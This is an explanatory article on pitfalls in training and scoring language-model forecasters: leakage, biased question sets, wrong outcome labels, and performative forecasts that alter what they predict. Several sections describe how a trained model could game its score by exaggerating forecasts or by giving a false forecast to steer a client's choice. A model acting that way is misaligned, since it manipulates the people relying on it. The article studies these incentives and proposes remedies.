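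A model's training data may include events after its stated cutoff date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reports that a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave October 2023 as its cutoff and responded that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When the prompt gave November as the cutoff, the model gave the meeting's correct date. This may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October. Testing a model only on events after its release is safer, as long as the developer doesn't change the model or its instructions later.

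### How much a leak improves the score

Even a partial leak of the outcome can make a model look much better. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe a leak that moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from its honest value to the actual outcome. This multiplies the forecast's error by 1 − w, so its Brier score falls to (1 − w)² times the honest score. If a model would honestly forecast 30% and the event happens, its score is 0.49. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 65%, lowers the score to 0.12, which is 75% of the improvement that knowing the answer would bring.

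A test of this used two copies of a language model, both trained on news-style documents about forecasting questions. Only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. One such document per question lowered the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 lowered it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. Leakage therefore shows most clearly in unusually good scores on events that other forecasters did not expect.

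Developers often look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie made a similar comparison for five leading models, but used only events after each model's cutoff, where leakage was impossible. Four of the five still did significantly better, relative to the crowd's forecasts, on the earlier questions. Training data is legitimately more informative about the weeks just after the cutoff than about events a year later, so a decline in performance over time doesn't prove leakage. Leakage can also occur without such a decline.

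A better test is to compare the model with a similar one that can't have seen the outcomes, or to look for a sudden change at the cutoff date. Legitimate knowledge should go out of date gradually, so a sudden drop at the cutoff suggests that the model had memorised outcomes. On the second test, GPT-5.5's advantage over earlier OpenAI models dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. However, only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff, and a separate comparison with other companies' models showed a smaller, non-significant drop. Zhang and Stadie found no significant drop at the cutoffs of three other leading models, though their tests could have missed a small leak.

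### Questions selected because they resolved

Suppose 1,000 questions ask whether various events will happen within ten years. Each event has a 20% chance, spread evenly over the decade. After one year, about 20 of the events have happened and 980 questions are still open. A developer who trains on the resolved questions has 20 cases, all with the answer "yes". A forecast of 100% gets the best Brier score on those cases, although the true chance is 20%.

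Danny Halawi and colleagues collected a dataset that contains questions of this kind, such as whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. Because the dataset includes only questions that resolved by January 2024, the answer to this one could only be yes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* estimates that such questions make up at least 3.8% of that dataset and at least 10% of another.

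A test set with the same bias won't reveal the fault, because the model's inflated forecasts score well there too. The forecasts are too high only when tested on a complete set of questions, especially those with distant deadlines. Keeping only questions whose deadlines have passed fixes this, because both answers were possible. Turtel and colleagues applied this rule to their test questions.

Questions written from news reports have a related bias, since journalists mostly report things that happened. Simple classifiers used such shortcuts to answer more than 80% of one set of these yes-or-no questions correctly. Many of the questions were also so specific that nobody would have asked them in advance, such as whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a certain block in Detroit. Adding altered versions with the opposite answer balances the outcomes but doesn't make the questions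 any less specific.

### Wrong outcomes

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* cites an error rate of 1% to 5% in a dataset where an AI search system determined the outcomes. If a share e of the outcomes is recorded the wrong way round at random, an event with probability p is recorded as "yes" with probability

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

If each outcome has a 5% chance of being recorded wrongly, an event with a 1% chance of happening will be recorded as happening 5.9% of the time, so training rewards a forecast of 5.9%. The errors don't affect a 50% forecast, but they pull forecasts near 0% or 100% toward the middle.

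The Brier score gives the model little incentive to make this adjustment. Reporting the true 1% instead of 5.9% raises the expected penalty by only 0.049², or 0.0024. Under the log score, the increase is 0.057. A developer who prefers the log score for rare events therefore needs especially reliable outcome data.

Errors that mostly go in one direction do more harm. If the system often records "no" for events that did happen because it can't find a report of them, the model learns to forecast too low across the board. Neither fault shows up in a test set that the same system resolved, so someone has to check a sample of outcomes by hand. If the error rate turns out to be 5% in both directions, subtracting 0.05 from the forecast and dividing by 0.9 recovers the true probability, which turns 5.9% back into 1%. Correcting the records is better, because error rates vary from one kind of question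 to another.

### Penalties for unusable answers

When a response contained no valid probability, Turtel and colleagues gave it a reward of −1 in training, the same as for certainty in the wrong answer. In their evaluation, they scored such a response as 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%.

Using 0.25 during training as well would have been risky. An honest forecast never has an expected Brier score above 0.25, but a badly calibrated one can. If a model says 95% when the true chance is 60%, its expected score is 0.24 + 0.35² ≈ 0.36, so it would do better by giving no answer. Early in training, when its forecasts are poor, the model might learn to stop answering before it learned to forecast well. With a reward of −1 for a missing answer, giving no answer is never better than giving a valid forecast.

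In an evaluation, the milder default score of 0.25 can hide failures. If a model averages 0.19 on the questions it answers but gives no usable answer to one in ten, its overall average rises only to 0.196. Reporting the share of unusable answers separately makes these failures visible.

Ye and colleagues subtract a separate penalty for formatting errors, such as probabilities that don't add up to about 100% or calls to tools that don't exist. They prove that this doesn't change the best forecast as long as the best forecaster can pass every check. The penalty is then zero for that forecaster and can only lower the rewards of others. The condition fails if, for example, the software accepts only whole percentages from 1 to 99 and the true chance is 0.2%. The proof also covers only which forecast is best, so a penalty can still affect how the model learns during training.

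Capping a score's penalty can also create a small incentive to misreport. To avoid infinite penalties, Ye and colleagues' log reward treats any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%. Someone who believes that an event has a 0.05% chance then does slightly better by saying 0%, because the penalty is the same if the event happens and slightly smaller if it doesn't. The expected gain is only about 0.0005. The paper's Brier reward needs no such cap.

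### Gibberish and guardrails

Removing the division eliminated most of the extreme forecasts in Turtel and colleagues' experiment, but the version without it produced the mixed-language gibberish described earlier. The Brier score may not get worse when a model writes gibberish, so developers have to read the responses to notice the problem.

Turtel and colleagues added guardrails to the run on more than 100,000 questions. These penalized such text and missing explanations, and could also add a bonus for a good explanation. The penalties fit the earlier proof, since a model can write clear English whatever its forecast is. The bonus is riskier because a model might get more reward by choosing reasoning that sounds convincing but leads to a slightly worse forecast, so the bonus needs to be small compared with the differences in Brier score.

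With the guardrails, gibberish became less common but didn't disappear. The share of forecasts in the outer tenths was 13.1%, compared with 39.3% for standard GRPO and 7.9% for the version without the division or guardrails. The run with guardrails also had ten times as much data, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the guardrails.

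## Forecasts that change the outcome

The proof that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting honestly assumes that the report doesn't affect the outcome. John McCarthy stated this assumption in his 1956 paper on scoring rules, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025). A forecast that starts a bank run violates the assumption. An election forecast may also violate it, because if it gives one party a 95% chance of winning, some of that party's supporters may not bother to vote. Researchers call forecasts that affect the outcome "performative".

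Some forecasts prompt actions that make them wrong. In a simplified example from Boeken and colleagues, officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always happens. The outbreak therefore never follows a forecast above 50%, such as 80%, and always follows any other forecast, such as 20%, so no forecast can be right.

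The sudden change at 50% causes this difficulty. If the true probability instead changes gradually with the forecast, at least one forecast, called a fixed point, equals the true probability that results from making it.

### A self-reinforcing forecast

Suppose that reporting a probability q of a bank run makes the true probability

p = 0.1 + 0.8q.

The only fixed point is 50%, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. Putting this p into the formula for the expected Brier score gives

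expected loss = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = 0.10 + 0.60q(1 − q).

This is highest at 50%, the only honest report. The table splits the loss into the two terms from the original proof.

| Report q | True probability p | Unpredictability, p(1 − p) | Misreporting, (q − p)² | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 70% | 66% | 0.224 | 0.002 | 0.226 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.148 | 0.006 | 0.154 |
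| 100% | 90% | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.100 |

A report of 0% also has an expected loss of 0.10, since it makes the true probability 10%. The forecaster therefore scores best by making the bank run either very likely or very unlikely, with a report that is 10 points too extreme. The expected score is the same in both cases, although depositors care a great deal whether the run happens.

The log score has a similar effect. Its best reports here are about 4% and 96%, which make the true probability about 13% and 87%, respectively. Either report gives an expected loss of 0.46, compared with 0.69 for the honest report.

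### How far the best report strays

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that no strictly proper rule avoids this problem. For every such rule and every probability strictly between 0% and 100%, they constructed a case in which that probability is the only fixed point but another report scores better.

The proof begins with a world in which every forecast comes exactly true. Every report is then honest, but reports that make the event more predictable have better expected scores. Weakening the forecast's influence very slightly leaves only one fixed point. The expected scores barely change, so a report that was clearly better than that fixed point before is still better. The bank example has this form, with the influence weakened by a fifth.

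Such cases are also the norm. If the relation between report and probability is a random smooth curve, then under mild conditions the chance that the best report is a fixed point strictly between 0% and 100% is zero. For the Brier score, a short calculation shows why. Let s be the slope of p, meaning how many points the true probability rises when the report rises by one point. If the best report lies between 0% and 100%, the slope of the expected loss is zero there, which gives

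q − p = s(q − ½).

The forecaster is honest only if the report has no influence at that point or is 50%. Otherwise, when s is positive, the best report is more extreme than the true probability. If the fixed point is 70% and s is 0.2, the best report is about 77%, which makes the true probability about 71%. Reporting 77% instead of 70% improves the expected score by only 0.003, so a forecaster with little influence also has little to gain from using it.

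Oesterheld and colleagues give general bounds on the error. For yes-or-no questions under the Brier score, they come to

distance from the true probability ≤ s/2,

distance from the fixed point ≤ s/(2(1 − s)),

where s is now the steepest slope anywhere, and the second bound requires s to be below 1. With a slope of 0.2, the report is at most 10 points from the truth and 12.5 points from the fixed point. The log score has a tighter bound of about 0.22s on the first distance, or 4.5 points in this case.

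In simulations where the true probability changes linearly with the forecast, the largest errors match the bounds for slopes up to 0.5. At steeper slopes, where the forecast has more influence, the best report is usually 0% or 100%, and the true probability follows it closely. At a slope of 0.8, the first bound allows an error of 40 points, but the largest actual error is 10 points. Strong influence can therefore make forecasts fairly accurate while badly distorting the outcomes they predict.

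The simulations also covered 948 random cases with five possible answers. The average distance between the reported and true probabilities was 0.10, equivalent to moving 7 percentage points from one answer to another. Because the relations were artificial, this result shows that large errors are possible but not how common they are in practice.

### When several forecasts would come true

In another bank example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the chance of a run depends on the forecast a newspaper publishes. The forecast matches the resulting chance at three fixed points, 10%, 60% and 90%, so the newspaper could honestly publish any of them. Their expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, where lower is better. The 10% and 90% forecasts therefore tie for the best score, even though one makes a run unlikely and the other makes it likely.

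A newspaper that cared only about its Brier score would announce that a run was certain, rather than report any of the three. By their formula, saying 100% makes the true probability 94.6% and has an expected loss of 0.054, compared with about 0.078 for the best report at the low end.

When a forecast affects the outcome, a fixed point is a forecast that equals the event's probability once the forecast has been made. For yes-or-no questions, the fixed point with the best expected score under any strictly proper rule is always the lowest or the highest one. So even a rule that eliminated misreporting would still give the forecaster a preference about what happens.

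### Which training methods exploit influence

If a training method compares the scores that different forecasts would receive after each has affected the outcome, it favours forecasts that change the outcome in ways that improve their score. Other methods treat the outcomes as fixed and move the forecast towards them.

Repeated fitting is of the second kind. Developers publish a model's forecasts, collect the outcomes and fit the next model to them. If the first forecast in the worked example is 20%, the event happens 26% of the time, so the second model forecasts 26%. The third forecasts 31%, and later ones approach 50%. With the three-point curve, the first forecast determines which fixed point later forecasts approach. They fall toward 10% if the first forecast is 59% and rise toward 90% if it is 61%. The process doesn't select for the fixed point that is better for the bank or for the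 more predictable one.

Ordinary gradient training behaves similarly. In the worked example, the true probability is 58% when the forecast is 60%. The average slope of the Brier score, 2(q − y), is then 2 × (0.60 − 0.58) = 0.04, so training lowers the forecast towards 58%. If the slope also included the forecast's effect on the event, it would be −0.12, and training would raise the forecast towards 100%.

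Reinforcement learning can include a forecast's effect on the outcome without computing it. Suppose a model publishes 50% on some occasions and 70% on others, and each report affects its own outcome. The average reward is −0.250 for the 50% reports and −0.226 for the 70% reports, so training makes the 70% reports more likely. Oesterheld and colleagues note that this happens with policy gradients, the method behind GRPO, and with any method that learns the average score of each report and picks the best.

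No-regret learning compares a forecaster's scores with those that better forecasts would have received on the same outcomes. In the worked example, a forecaster who always says 100% sees the event happen 90% of the time. Saying 90% would have scored 0.09 instead of 0.10 on those outcomes, a regret of 0.01 per question. Average regret goes to zero only if average prediction error does too, so no-regret learning leads to fixed points. This result depends on holding the outcomes fixed. If regret also counts how other forecasts would have changed the outcomes, the forecaster reduces it by exploiting its influence on them.

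Prediction markets also end up close to a fixed point if every trader is small. A trader who can't move the price much has little influence on the outcome through it, and profits by correcting the price when it differs from the true probability.

Training on past questions doesn't reward a model for influencing events, because the events happened before it made its forecasts. Training on live questions could, but Han and colleagues only stored their models' forecasts until the outcomes were known, so the rewards could hardly reflect any influence. They could reflect it if a developer published each forecast, or traded on it, before the question resolved.

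*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways in which models could come to exploit their influence even without such rewards. A model might learn to search for the report with the best expected score, and continue to do so once people read its forecasts. Companies might also keep whichever models score best in use, which selects for influence even if no single training step rewards it. These are conjectures about how training might generalise, and the experiments below don't test them on real events.

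### Bettors who changed the outcome

The clearest evidence that people change outcomes to profit from a forecast comes from prediction markets in 2026, where bettors influenced outcomes through their own actions rather than through readers' beliefs.

In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, compared trading on Binance, the largest Bitcoin exchange, before and after the launch. Net buying or selling in the last ten seconds before each contract closed rose by about 50%. When the two outcomes were about equally likely, and the result was therefore easiest to change, the increase was 3.9 times as large as at other times. In those close cases, about a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, which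 suggests the late trades were not based on real information.

Dai and colleagues then examined the 10% of windows with the most unusual late trading. When this trading went against a side that the market had given at least a 90% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. This difference alone is weak evidence of manipulation, because any large late trade can change who wins. But 821 accounts made $8.2 million in these windows and only broke even in the others, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million.

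The strongest evidence came from a rule change in August, when Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, soon taken over the last 60 seconds. A ten-second push then had only a sixth of its former effect. In the 79 days before the change, the 921 accounts identified by the same method made $7.4 million in the suspicious windows. In the 79 days after it, they made $8,000. The researchers infer manipulation from profits and timing because they can't observe traders' intentions, but other explanations, such as hedging, don't fit this pattern well.

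In a second case, Polymarket settled bets on Paris's daily high temperature using a sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. On 15 April 2026, after the day had begun to cool, the sensor's reading rose from 16.9 to 21.9 degrees in 12 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. A similar jump had occurred on 6 April. People bet about $1.4 million on the two days, and one trader made more than $21,000 on 15 April. The French weather service filed a police complaint alleging tampering, but the cause was unconfirmed when *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) was published. Tampering with the sensor would not change the weather, but it could change which bets paid out, because Polymarket used the sensor's reading.

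The Straits Times also mentions an Israeli journalist who said Polymarket users pressed him to change a story about missile strikes. This is one person's account, but it describes the same weakness, since markets often use news reports to settle bets.

There is much less evidence that published odds change elections. The effect is plausible, but the sources below don't establish it or estimate its size. NDTV Profit's *The World Doesn't Need Prediction Markets* argues that when a candidate's odds reach 80%, donors, journalists and volunteers respond in ways that improve the candidate's chances, but it offers no data. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), a simulation study, leaves the effect of prices on voters to future research. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) worries that forecasts are often attempts to shape the future, especially when powerful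 companies control the systems that make them.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

One remedy is to score only forecasts that can't have influenced the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed this in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. With a small probability, the setup hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle under a proper scoring rule. Otherwise people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward. Because only unread answers are scored, the oracle has no reason to manipulate its readers. It does best by forecasting what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, so Armstrong and O'Rourke call it a counterfactual oracle.

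The drawback is that the forecast can be wrong whenever somebody reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If people saw the prediction, the actual profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 when people saw a prediction of 6. Only a prediction of 10.5 would have been correct once people saw it. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones.

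For warnings, this can be an advantage. People who ask about a coming epidemic want to know what will happen if they do nothing, and hope to prove the forecast wrong. Investors reading a published company forecast would rather have 10.5.

The method also makes learning slow. If the system hides 1% of answers, 1,000 questions provide only about ten outcomes to learn from. When the system hides an answer, its users must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be forecasting a world in which people read the second one's answer. Someone must also take any action needed to produce the outcome. To learn whether a medical treatment works, for example, doctors must try it even when the forecast is hidden.

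*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the world model that the system uses for planning. Users can read every answer, but the forecasts depend on how well the system models a world in which nobody reads them.

### Changing the scoring rule

Another remedy is to keep publishing the forecasts but change the scoring rule. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that the misreport can be made as small as one likes with a rule whose weight on each decision threshold c grows as e^(Kc). The best report then differs from the true probability by s/K, which shrinks as K grows. In the worked example, K = 80 reduces the difference to 1 percentage point, with a best report of 55% and a true probability of 54%.

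Such a rule is hardly usable because it would penalize a small misreport near 67% about 600,000 times as heavily as the same misreport near 50%. A model trained with it would therefore learn almost nothing about events with probabilities near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such small errors has this kind of imbalance. With three or more possible answers, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

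Boeken and colleagues instead remove the term p(1 − p), which rewards predictability. This requires several outcomes that follow the same forecast. If the event happens in a share p̂ of n such cases, the loss is

(p̂ − q)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

The second term corrects for chance variation in p̂, so the average is exactly (q − p)². In the worked example, a report of 100% now has an expected loss of 0.01 and a report of 50% has none. If there are several fixed points, each has an expected loss of zero, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer one. The method suits forecasts that apply to many similar cases, but not a forecast of a presidential election, which happens only once.

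### A forecast for each possible action

In the Covid example, a forecaster can give two correct forecasts, many cases without distancing and few with it, even though no single number could be right. Publishing both may change what officials do, but it doesn't change what happens after each choice. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures for several levels of emissions. Boeken and colleagues show that a correct forecast may not exist unless the condition, such as distancing or the level of emissions, covers every way the forecast can affect the outcome.

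The forecaster can still influence which action people take. Suppose a company is choosing between two product launches and will pick the one with the higher forecast. Launch A has a 50% chance of success and launch B has a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports these probabilities honestly, the company picks A and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster says 20% for A and 25% for B, the company picks B and the expected score improves to 0.19. Nobody can check the false forecast for A because the company never launches it. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm described this problem in 2010, and Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules, including the Brier and log scores, can't solve it in general.

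If the company sometimes picks each launch at random and divides the score by the probability of that choice, honest forecasts for both launches have the best expected score. But a client would then sometimes have to take even terrible actions. Alternatively, paying the forecaster according to how well the chosen launch does removes the reason to steer the company towards B, and adding a small proper score rewards an accurate number for A. Hudson objects that it is often hard to put a value on every possible outcome.

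Conditional forecasts can also mislead an honest client. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of asking whether the economy will do badly if the Democrats win. They may win because the economy is already bad, so the answer can be yes even if their victory does no harm. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying this with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

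### Forecasters who check each other

Hudson proposes asking two or more forecasters about each action and paying each one the difference between their own score and the average score of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by making the event more predictable, because that improves everyone's score equally. Forecasters gain only by being more accurate about the action the client takes, whereas contests for a single prize reward exaggeration.

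For each launch, the company uses the more favourable of the two forecasts. If Ida says 20% for launch A and Karl honestly says 50%, the company still picks A, and Ida's expected score is 0.09 worse than Karl's. If both say 20%, either can gain 0.09 by switching to 50%. Hudson proves that every equilibrium leads to the best action and an honest forecast for it, and that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule achieves this.

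In an artificial test with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained models with an algorithm that accounted for their influence on the choice of action. Under an ordinary score, the models became less accurate about the actions overall, and the client's results stopped improving. Under the joint score, accuracy and the client's results both kept improving. Models that had already learned to manipulate the choice also did so less under joint scoring.

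The proofs assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities. If Ida knows more about launch B than Karl does, she can expect to beat him on B, so she may still want the company to choose it. The test included only small differences in the models' information.

Joint scoring also needs forecasts that are conditional on actions. Otherwise, a forecaster can gain by moving the event towards her own forecast. Suppose in the worked example that Karl says 50% and the newspapers print only Ida's forecast. If she says 60%, the true probability becomes 58%, which is 2 points from her forecast and 8 from Karl's, so her expected score is 0.006 better than his.
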